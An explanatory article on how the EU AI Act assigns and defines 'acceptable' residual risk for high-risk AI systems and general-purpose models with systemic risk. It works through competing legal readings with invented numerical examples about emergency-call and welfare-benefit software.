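# Acceptable Residual Risk and Systemic Risk Acceptance Criteria in EU AI Law

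## How the AI Act assigns the judgement of risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Like every EU regulation, it binds companies directly, without national laws to put it into effect. The EU published it in July 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and changed some provisions on who assesses these systems before sale. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the wording of Article 9, on risk management, did not change.

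The Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, the highest of which covers nine practices that the Act bans. They include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The legislators judged the risk of these practices themselves and left companies little to decide, although the ban on sexual images depends in some cases on whether the company took reasonable safety measures. Most AI systems are at the other end of the scale and carry few duties or none. Makers of chatbots, for example, mainly have to let people know they are dealing with a machine.

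High-risk AI systems lie between the two. A company may sell them in the EU if they meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the laws listed in Annex I provide for an outside assessment of that kind of product, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. In the second, the system serves a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit.

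Some systems that look high-risk are exempt from Article 9. Cars, aircraft, trains and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery fall under Section B of Annex I, and their makers follow the safety laws of their own sector. The EU is to add corresponding AI requirements to those laws later. An Annex III system is also exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception never covers systems that profile people. The company itself decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning, register the system and give the documents to an authority on request, but it does not need prior approval.

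### Provider, deployer, purpose and risk

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. For example, a software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool on job applications is a deployer.

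Under Article 25, the supermarket chain becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider if it turns an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use.

The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The provider therefore determines much of what its own risk assessment has to cover. If the software firm specifies that its tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, the assessment starts from the risks of that use. If a brochure also promises good results for hiring nurses, the intended purpose includes that use, and the assessment has to cover it too.

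Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Article 3 does not define harm, but Article 9 indicates which harms count by requiring the provider to look for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects these rights, which include privacy and non-discrimination. A surgical robot that cuts in the wrong place does harm in this sense, and so does a hiring tool that marks down older applicants.

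The definition also lacks a rule for combining probability and severity. One common method is to multiply them. If severity is rated on a numerical scale, a harm of severity 1 that affects one user in 1,000 scores 0.001, the same as a harm of severity 100 that affects one user in 100,000. A provider that instead sorts risks into a table of categories, with every grave harm in the top row, would treat the second as much worse. Both methods fit Article 3(2). For fundamental rights, severity itself is hard to rate, because there is no agreed unit for the severity of an unfair rejection.

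### The steps of Article 9

The provider of a high-risk AI system must set up, document and maintain a risk management system. This is a procedure and need not involve any software. The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes it as a process that the provider repeats over the whole life of the product.

The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the tool for its intended purpose. If the firm trained the tool on ten years of hiring decisions, one obvious risk is that the tool has learned the preferences of past managers and ranks women below equally qualified men. Another is that it misreads CVs with an unusual layout.

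The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks by working out how often the tool misranks people and how much a misranked applicant loses. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, for example an employer who rejects everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. Once customers are using the tool, the provider must also evaluate any further risks that appear in the data it collects from them under the monitoring duty in Article 72.

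The firm might then retrain the tool on better data, add a check that flags lopsided rankings, and give employers written instructions and training. Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through development, design or technical information, so Article 9 does not require the firm to address prejudice among recruiters in general.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the risk management measures. The provider must consider it for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and in both cases it must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9(5) makes this a condition on the measures, separate from the four steps listed in Article 9(2). If the residual risk is too high, the provider must take further measures, and if none of them reduces it enough, the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market.

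To support all these steps, the provider must test the system before sale against performance measures it has set in advance. A company that already runs a risk management process under another EU law, as makers of medical devices do, may include the steps of Article 9 in that process.

### Who makes the judgement, and who checks it

Article 9(5) requires that a system's remaining risk be judged acceptable but does not specify who makes that judgement. The neighbouring provisions leave little doubt that it is the provider, the company that wants to sell the system. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for ensuring that its system meets the requirements, including those of Article 9. Article 17 makes the risk management system part of the provider's own quality management, for which the provider must also set out who in the company is responsible for what. Under Article 47, the provider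 signs an EU declaration of conformity and thereby assumes responsibility for compliance.

Before sale, the system must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that it meets the requirements. In other parts of product law, this often involves a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation that a member state has approved. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers instead follow a procedure of internal control without a notified body, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The software firm examines its own quality management and technical documentation and concludes that the tool complies. It then signs the declaration, affixes the CE marking (which shows conformity with EU rules), registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling it. No outsider has to review the judgement on residual risk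 before the tool is used on the first applicant. Authorities can examine the documents afterwards, and the provider must keep them for ten years.

Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the substitute specifications that the Commission can adopt. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

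For AI in regulated products, who judges the risk depends on the product. The provider follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law, and the requirements of the AI Act become part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment preserves this option. According to recital 20 of the amending regulation, a product does not need a notified body merely because it contains a high-risk AI system. However, the manufacturer can use the option only if it has also applied standards or substitute specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Under Article 2(13), introduced by the amendment, the Commission is to specify by August 2027 where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases.

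The EU can revise its reliance on internal control without a new law. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to bring notified bodies into the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standardisation organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

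### The second regime: models with systemic risk

The rules so far apply to AI systems with a particular use. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Examples include the language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The most capable ones count as models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

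A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The European Commission says this threshold is under review. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. The provider of a model above it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides.

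Providers of such models have had four extra duties under Article 55 since August 2025. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Both regimes can apply to one product. If the CV-sorting tool runs on a large language model with systemic risk, the software firm is responsible for the tool under Article 9, while the model's provider is responsible for the model under Article 55 and must give the firm enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do.

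Article 55 is short, and the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, and a provider that does not must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

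Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to follow a sequence much like that of Article 9. They identify systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce those that are not. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they must also write down and justify their own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, in a document that they share with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they find the risks acceptable by those criteria. Article 9 does not explicitly require providers of high-risk systems to write down their criteria, although they must document their risk management as a whole.

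### Acceptable, but at what level?

Both regimes thus depend on the word "acceptable". The word appears in Article 9 of the Act, but for general-purpose models it comes from the Code, since Article 55 contains only the duty to assess and mitigate. Neither Article 9 nor the Code specifies what level of risk is acceptable. The Act sets figures for other things, such as the computing power above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk and the number of years a company must keep its files, but it sets none for the probability of injury or the rate of wrongful rejections that a provider may leave in place.

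A single acceptable level of risk would have been hard to set, because Article 9 covers exam scoring, credit rating and surgical robots, and a tolerable failure rate for one would be absurd for another. But without a set level, each firm judges the risk of a product it wants to sell. Two firms could build CV-sorting tools that disadvantage women to the same degree. One might find the remaining risk unacceptable and withhold its tool, while the other finds it acceptable, signs its declaration in good faith and sells. The wording of Article 9 does not settle which firm judged correctly.

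## What "acceptable" residual risk means in Article 9

One sentence in Article 9(5) sets the standard by which a provider judges the risk left after its control measures. In the current version on the European Commission's website, the measures must be such that the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the "overall residual risk" of the system are "judged to be acceptable". Lawyers and standards bodies have proposed at least five ways to decide what is acceptable, and these can give opposite results for the same product.

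### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Some software listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when a caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. It is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that evaluate emergency calls.

The Act does not define "hazard", but its definition of risk follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, almost word for word. The guide defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Examples include a strong accent that the software mishears, a network failure, and a dispatcher who stops listening because the software is usually right. "Each hazard" means that the provider judges these one at a time, so a tiny risk from network failures does not make up for a large one from misheard accents.

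"Relevant" has no definition either. The simplest reading ties it to the limit in Article 9(3), so that a provider need not judge risks that it cannot reasonably reduce. The drafting history counts against reading the word as permission to ignore small risks. The European Parliament proposed the word "significant" where it wanted to leave small risks out, and the final Article 9 does not contain that word.

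The phrase "judged to be acceptable" sets no standard for the provider's judgement. If an honest opinion were enough, a reckless firm would satisfy Article 9 more easily than a careful one, which makes little sense in a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should also justify their significant decisions. A provider therefore needs a standard that lets outsiders check its reasons.

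### Article 9 as a backup

The Act's other requirements do not supply that standard. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) credits Jonas Schuett with working out how the parts of Article 9 fit together. Schuett describes the article as a backup. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but the Act's drafters assumed that some risk would remain even after a provider had met them all. Article 9 requires the provider to find that risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. The maker of the emergency-call software could train it on excellent recordings and write clear instructions, but would still have to keep it off the market if it missed too many cardiac arrests.

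One objection is that Article 9 matters mainly at an earlier stage, because Article 8 requires providers to take their risk management into account when they apply the other requirements. Fraser and Bello y Villarino stress this role, since the level of acceptable risk then affects how much effort and money a provider must spend on data or oversight. The two roles are compatible. A provider can use its risk assessment to decide how closely dispatchers should supervise the software, and then check what risk remains with that supervision in place.

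Article 9(3) is a more serious difficulty for Schuett's account. It limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, a limit that was only a Council proposal when Schuett wrote but is now law. A grave risk that no design change or instruction could reasonably reduce falls outside Article 9, so the backup has a gap. The gap is probably narrow, since providing technical information counts as reducing risk and there are few dangers that a provider cannot at least warn its customers about.

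### How the wording changed

The three opening positions were the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021, the Council's position of 6 December 2022 and the Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that prepared the final negotiations. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, shows the Commission's and the Parliament's wording side by side. The sentence on acceptable risk was then in Article 9(4).

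| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from single hazards | "any residual risk" | "relevant residual risk" | "relevant residual risk" |
| Judgement | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
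| Benefits of the system | not mentioned | weighed against measures during testing | not mentioned |
| Explanation to the customer | residual risks | residual risks and the reasons for accepting them | not in Article 9(5) |

The change from "any" to "relevant" narrowed the duty. Under the Commission's draft, a provider would have had to judge every residual risk, including those it could do nothing about.

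The word "reasonably" would have given the judgement a legal standard, since courts have long experience of deciding what a reasonable person would do. The negotiators left it out of the sentence on residual risk but used it elsewhere in the article. Providers have to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and Article 9(3) adopted the Council's limit to risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce. One can infer that the negotiators rejected a reasonableness test for residual risk, or equally that they thought the word unnecessary because an unreasonable judgement would not count as a proper judgement anyway.

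On design, the final text adopts the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible", which excludes demands that engineers cannot meet but, like "possible", does not refer to cost. The final text drops the Parliament's proposal to weigh measures against the system's benefits, which matters for anyone who wants to justify a risk by those benefits. It also drops the proposed duty to tell customers why the provider accepted the remaining risks. Providers must still inform customers about risks under Article 13, but they can keep their reasoning in their files.

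### The trouble with "as far as possible"

Before the final negotiations, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that the Commission's draft was unworkable, based on a comparison with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. The draft closely followed that regulation, which also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but left out its definition of the phrase. Under the definition, manufacturers reduce risk only up to the point where further reduction would harm the balance of benefit and risk. Without it, the phrase sets no limit on how far risk must be reduced.

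Medical device makers had already faced this problem. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, used to treat "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that takes cost into account. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. The group representing the bodies that certify devices reported that it was now unclear when a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. One piece of advice in the industry was to keep cost analysis in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. In practice, "state of the art" seems to mean current good practice.

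Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same in AI, where a provider can always add one more safeguard. They expected firms to stop somewhere for reasons they would not disclose, and to justify it by citing industry practice. The evidence for this is fairly thin, consisting mainly of a paper by the certifiers' group and some trade and consultancy websites. It shows confusion and a temptation to hide calculations, but not that devices became less safe.

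Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose letting providers weigh costs against risks, but they raise a strong objection to their own proposal. Companies have an interest in concluding that a safeguard is too expensive, and engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should bear. A strict rule at least warns careless firms that regulators will not tolerate them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that a strict rule only hides the choice, because someone still decides when to stop reducing risk. Under the Commission's draft, it would have been standards committees and the largest technology companies. They point to Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in AI products because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. They would rather have providers weigh costs openly, give safety more weight than money and follow guidance from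 regulators and the people affected.

The final Act uses "technically feasible", which they preferred to "possible". They preferred it partly because the Commission had no record of reading the phrase literally. But they thought it workable only alongside the Parliament's other references to reasonableness and benefit, and the negotiators removed the most explicit of these. Their criticism of the 2021 draft therefore still applies in part to the law in force.

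### Five readings of "acceptable"

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the "current values of society". Basing the standard on public values suits a law on fundamental rights. But a software company has no obvious way to find out what society accepts, and opinion may differ between Portugal and Finland. The Commission wrote in 2000 that deciding on an acceptable level of risk is "an eminently political responsibility", as Fraser and Bello y Villarino recall. A defender of the definition can answer that providers can find evidence of society's values in the accident rates people live with, safety laws for similar products and court rulings on discrimination, and can consult the groups their systems affect. Used this way, the definition gives providers a list of things to consider, but two honest providers could still reach different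 results.

On another reading, a residual risk is acceptable if it is no worse than good practice in the industry allows. This is the easiest test to check, because an authority can compare the product with its rivals. But it is close to circular, since providers themselves set the practice. In a new field, even the best available product may also be dangerous. In favour of this reading, the Act uses the "generally acknowledged state of the art" as a yardstick, and public bodies have some influence on the standards that record it. These are good reasons to treat good practice as a minimum, but they do not show that following it makes a product safe enough.

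Annex I of the Medical Devices Regulation requires a device's remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient or user. ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with electric current. Reducing its power below the effective level would lower the risk but defeat the device's purpose, so the manufacturer need not do it. Conversely, a device with little benefit may be unacceptable even if its risk is modest.

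The AI Act has no such clause, and its negotiators dropped the Parliament's reference to benefits. Applying the test to AI also raises a question of fairness. A patient usually bears a device's risk and also gets its benefit, whereas a hiring tool saves the employer money and puts the risk on the applicant. Supporters of the test can point out that Article 1 lists support for innovation among the Act's aims, and that if benefits were ignored, software that saves lives would face the same limit as software that calculates bonuses. The fairness problem may mean that a provider should count only benefits to the people at risk, or at least give those benefits priority.

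A fourth reading borrows the idea of reasonable care from negligence law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list the four factors that common-law courts consider: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution would cost and how much it would reduce the activity's usefulness. Very low speed limits, for example, would prevent most car accidents but make cars much less useful to the public. Economists often turn this into a rule that a firm should take a precaution if the monetary value of the harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Under this approach, small risks need little or no treatment, because each further euro buys less safety.

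This reading fits Article 9(4), under which measures should achieve "an appropriate balance". But the negotiators removed "reasonably" from the sentence on acceptable risk, and a rule that treats a euro of cost like a euro of harm is hard to reconcile with a law on rights. Courts can answer the second objection by giving the factors different weights. Judges in negligence cases seldom calculate exactly and mostly look for an obvious mismatch between the precaution and the danger.

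The fifth reading, "as low as reasonably practicable", sets that weighting in advance. It comes from British safety law, and its leading case is a 1949 judgment on a mining accident. A firm must take a safety measure unless the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure removes, so a measure whose burden somewhat outweighs its benefit is still compulsory. Some practitioners also require a greater disproportion as the risk grows. Fraser and Bello y Villarino proposed this test as a compromise between the Commission and the Parliament.

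Teichmann goes further and finds the test in the final Act (*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2026). Teichmann maps the Act onto the three bands of British risk regulation. Prohibited practices are intolerable, most ordinary AI is broadly acceptable, and high-risk systems are tolerable if the provider reduces their risks until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. The provider should be able to explain why the remaining risk is minor or outweighed by safeguards and benefits. As techniques improve, the acceptable level of risk falls.

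The wording gives this interpretation limited support. Article 9(5) contains neither "reasonably practicable" nor "grossly disproportionate". Teichmann treats "as far as possible" as another way of expressing the same test, although the Commission had told device makers for years that the two were different. Teichmann's footnote for the central claim cites a paper on the acceptability of investment risk, which has no bearing on what the EU legislators meant. The interpretation is easier to defend on practical grounds. Article 9 needs some limit on how far providers must reduce risk, the words "appropriate balance" leave room for one, and this test is familiar to safety engineers and favours caution. A provider could sensibly adopt it as policy, but relying on it as the legal standard is risky because no wording in the Act confirms it.

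### One tool, five answers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Callers in a region report 5,000 cardiac arrests a year by phone. Human dispatchers working alone miss 25 of them, and the emergency-call software misses 10. The provider could add a second speech model, trained on more recordings, which would cut the misses to 6 but cost €2 million a year. One in ten patients whose arrest goes unnoticed would have survived with a prompt response, and health planners value a prevented death at €3 million.

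On these figures, the second model would prevent four misses and therefore 0.4 deaths a year, a benefit worth €1.2 million. Whether the software is acceptable without the second model depends on how "acceptable" is interpreted.

| Reading | Software as it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Values of society | Probably acceptable | The public already lives with 25 misses, but it may expect more of a machine |
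| Good practice | Depends on rivals | Acceptable if similar products miss about 10, not if they miss 6 |
| Benefit against risk | Acceptable | It prevents 15 misses a year compared with dispatchers alone |
| Reasonable care, costs and harm weighted equally | Acceptable | The second model costs €2 million and prevents €1.2 million of harm |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Not acceptable | €2 million is less than three times €1.2 million |

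The last row assumes that a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at three times the value of the harm prevented, or €3.6 million here. If the second model cost €4 million, the software would pass without it. The calculation depends on a multiplier that is not in the Act and on a monetary value for human life that many people would dispute.

Passing the benefit test may not be enough under medical device law, which also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The second model would improve that balance, and its cost is irrelevant under the Commission's strict view. A manufacturer could therefore have to add the model even though the software already does more good than harm.

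The AI Act contains a similar complication. Article 9(5)(a) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through "adequate" design "in as far as technically feasible". The second model is a feasible design measure, so the provision, read literally, requires the provider to add it at any price, even if ten misses a year are acceptable. A provider that refuses would have to argue that a design can be "adequate" without every feasible improvement, and that Article 9(4) allows it to strike a balance. Both arguments are plausible, but the provider cannot rely on the word "acceptable" alone.

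The average can also hide a problem with a single hazard. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 arrests involve callers who speak the local language poorly, and six of the ten misses occur among them. The software then misses 2.4 per cent of these cases and fewer than 0.1 per cent of the others. If dispatchers miss 0.5 per cent in both groups, the software misses nearly five times as many arrests as they do in the first group, though far fewer overall. Article 9(5) requires a judgement on each hazard, so the provider cannot use the good average to excuse the failure with these callers.

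### Why overall risk needs its own judgement

The reverse can also happen, when each hazard looks harmless but the system as a whole does not. Apart from missed arrests, the software could have rare technical failures, such as a faulty update or a lost connection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has twenty such hazards, all independent, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 1 in 500.

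A provider that accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each hazard has therefore accepted twenty times that risk for the product as a whole. If 100 emergency services use the software, together they should expect such a death in about one year in five. A provider that had set a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole system would have to reduce the risk further, even though each of the twenty hazards met its own limit.

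Real hazards are seldom independent. If one power cut can trigger several failures, they will tend to occur in the same year, so the chance of at least one is lower than 1 in 500. But failures that happen together may do more harm than the same failures spread over time. The provider may also have estimated the risk from a software crash by assuming that a backup phone line works. If the event that causes the crash also cuts the backup line, that estimate is too low, and so is any total that includes it.

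Control measures also affect one another. Making the software more sensitive would reduce the risk of missed cardiac arrests, but it would also raise more false alarms and send ambulances away from other patients. Whether the product becomes safer overall depends on how many patients wait longer as a result, and the provider can find that out only by looking at the whole system. Article 9(4) also requires the provider to consider how its measures interact.

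Harms of different kinds cannot be added together. A delayed ambulance and a leaked recording of a distressed caller have no common unit, so the provider has to compare them in words and give its reasons. Even without a numerical total, judging the system as a whole closes an easy loophole. The Act does not define a hazard, so a provider could divide "the software mishears the caller" into twenty narrower hazards, one for each accent or type of background noise, until each fell below its limit without any reduction in the overall risk.

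## Which risks count: foreseeable misuse and vulnerable groups

A provider can make a product look safer by splitting its hazards into small pieces or, more simply, by leaving some out. Article 9 therefore also specifies which risks a provider must consider before judging any of them acceptable.

A welfare office might use software that reads each application for housing benefit and recommends approval or refusal to a caseworker, who makes the decision. The software would be high-risk because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to benefits.

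### From intended use to attack

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The European Commission's *Recital 65* page ties this to "readily predictable human behaviour", given the characteristics and use of the particular system. The provider must therefore consider how people are likely to use the system, including in ways that go against its instructions.

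| What happens | Category | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker studies the file, checks the recommendation and decides | Intended use | Assess and reduce the risks, and test that the software works for this |
| A caseworker accepts every recommendation without opening the file | Foreseeable misuse | Assess and reduce the risks |
| A debt collector bribes an official to run its debtors through the software | Probably unforeseeable abuse | Nothing at first, but evaluate the risk if monitoring reveals it |
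| A hacker alters the software so that it refuses everyone from one town | Deliberate attack | Protect the system under the Act's cybersecurity requirement |

The provider writes the intended purpose, so it decides which uses are intended and which are misuse. Calling a use misuse means less testing, because Article 9(6) requires tests of consistent performance only for the intended purpose, but the risks of foreseeable misuse still count.

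Providers probably have to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse, though the wording leaves a small doubt. As the European Commission reproduces it, Article 9(2) requires providers to evaluate these risks in point (b), but the measures in point (d) address only the risks identified in point (a), which concerns intended use. Read literally, these points would let a provider evaluate the risks of misuse and do nothing about them. That reading is hard to defend, because Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, and Recital 65 expressly mentions mitigation for foreseeable misuse. The recital encourages providers to train their systems further to deal with misuse, but does not require them to.

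The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, adds two notes to the legal definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and foreseeable behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users", according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a shop page that reproduces the opening pages of the May 2026 draft. The draft defines a user as a person who interacts with the system, which may include applicants as well as caseworkers. For example, an applicant who learns online which phrases the software favours and copies them into the form is misusing it in a deliberate and quite predictable way.

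Misuse, like an attack, can be intentional, but a person who misuses a system uses the functions it offers, while an attacker tampers with it or breaks into it. This distinction matters less because the draft standard also treats cyber threats as possible hazards, so a provider that follows it would list a likely attack alongside foreseeable misuse.

Misuse can also result from interactions between AI systems, without anyone misbehaving. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another company's system uses that rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first company recalibrates its ratings, the alarm system may receive values outside the range for which its maker validated it, and may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The alarm system's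 maker can foresee that such an update will happen, but not when.

### The caseworker who stops reading

The instructions for the benefits software tell caseworkers to study every file, but the welfare office is short of staff and some caseworkers accept the software's recommendation without doing so. Having a human make the decision does not change the software's legal class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems explain that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose.

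Counting foreseeable misuse can change the size of the risk. In an invented example, 10,000 eligible people apply for a benefit each year, and the software wrongly recommends refusing 400 of them. Caseworkers who read the files catch three in four of these errors, so if they read every file, 100 people are wrongly refused. If caseworkers instead misuse the software by accepting its recommendation unread in 40 per cent of cases, 160 of the 400 errors go uncorrected. They miss another 60 of the remaining 240, which brings the total to 220 wrongful refusals. A provider that considers only the intended use would underestimate the harm by more than half.

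The misuse is easy to foresee, since Article 14, on human oversight, mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 9(5) also requires the provider to consider the training it can expect the deployer's staff to have and the "presumable context" of use, which for a welfare office may well include a backlog.

Nothing in Article 9 releases a provider from considering misuse even if the person misusing the system also breaks a rule, and most foreseeable misuse involves somebody ignoring the instructions. The provider could still object, with some justification, that the office caused the problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes deployers' main duty concerning misuse as taking measures to ensure use in line with the instructions, and an office that tolerates unread refusals is probably in breach of that duty.

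The provider would be in a worse position if its brochure promised that staff could clear a file in one minute. Hurried decisions would then count as intended use, and the provider would have to show that the software performs well enough for decisions made that quickly.

### Risks that the provider cannot reduce

Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. A software company cannot hire caseworkers for a welfare office, so the staff shortage does not count. The risk that caseworkers approve refusals without reading them does count, because the company could make the software ask for a written reason before each refusal, or show the evidence before the recommendation.

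Development, design and technical information may be unable to reduce some serious risks. For example, the prospect of being assessed by a machine might frighten some people out of applying at all, and they might lose their homes as a result. If neither a redesign nor a clear explanation would bring them back, Article 9(3), read literally, excludes this risk, so the provider need not judge whether it is acceptable and may sell the software. This is odd, because if the provider could halve an equally grave risk, it would have to bring that risk down to an acceptable level.

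One defence of the literal reading is that a law addressed to software companies should not hold them responsible for things they cannot influence, and that governments can decide for themselves whether to use machines in welfare offices.

A stricter reading rests on the fact that the provider also designs the system's function. The provider could build software that only approves applications and passes the rest to a caseworker without comment. If that would reassure people, design can reduce the risk, and the risk still counts. On this view, Article 9(3) mainly excludes problems that would exist without the product. The word "reasonably" is an obstacle to this reading, because a provider can argue that giving up half of a product's function is not a reasonable way to reduce a risk.

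Fraser and Bello y Villarino support the result of the stricter reading, though they wrote before the limit became law. They argued that even after its provider has managed the risks as well as possible, a system can be unacceptable if the remaining risk is too great for its benefit. The stricter reading also fits the Act's protective purpose better, but the literal one is closer to its wording. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the courts have not had to choose. Even if Article 9 has this gap, Article 82 allows authorities to demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

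### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether, in view of its intended purpose, the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate", on other vulnerable groups. It sets no stricter risk limit for these groups, but Article 9(5) makes the duty binding, because a provider that has noticed a greater danger to children cannot then judge the remaining risk as if all users were adults.

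The Act does not define a vulnerable group, but the draft standard defines the term broadly. According to iTeh Standards, the definition includes people whose socio-economic circumstances or protected characteristics, such as disability or ethnic origin, increase their exposure to risk. It always includes people under 18, and can include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood or place in society, or who have little means of contesting a decision. The circumstances may be temporary, such as illness, debt, migration or the loss of a job. The draft also goes beyond Article 9(9) by requiring providers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose when identifying vulnerable groups.

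Under this definition, almost everyone who applies for housing benefit is vulnerable. All of a product's users can be vulnerable because the draft compares each person's exposure with what it would be without their circumstances, not with other users' exposure. The provider of such a product cannot base its estimates of harm on someone with savings and a lawyer, because a wrongful refusal that would merely annoy that person may make an applicant lose their home. Since the provider cannot give everyone priority, it still has to find out which applicants are worse off than the rest.

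### A good average and a small group

In the welfare office example, if caseworkers read every file, 100 of the 10,000 entitled applicants are wrongly refused. The software makes more errors when applicants have no fixed address, and 36 of the 300 entitled applicants in that position are wrongly refused. Their rate of wrongful refusal is 12 per cent, against 0.7 per cent for everyone else, although the average of 1 per cent may seem acceptable.

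As with the emergency callers who speak the local language poorly, the good average does not excuse the failure, and a refusal probably harms these 300 people more than it would most applicants. If the provider would not sell software that wrongly refused applicants at this rate overall, or 1,200 of the 10,000, it needs a reason for accepting the rate for people without an address. The group's small size is a poor reason, since each member bears the same risk whatever the size. If the members of a group share a protected characteristic, the difference may also be unlawful discrimination.

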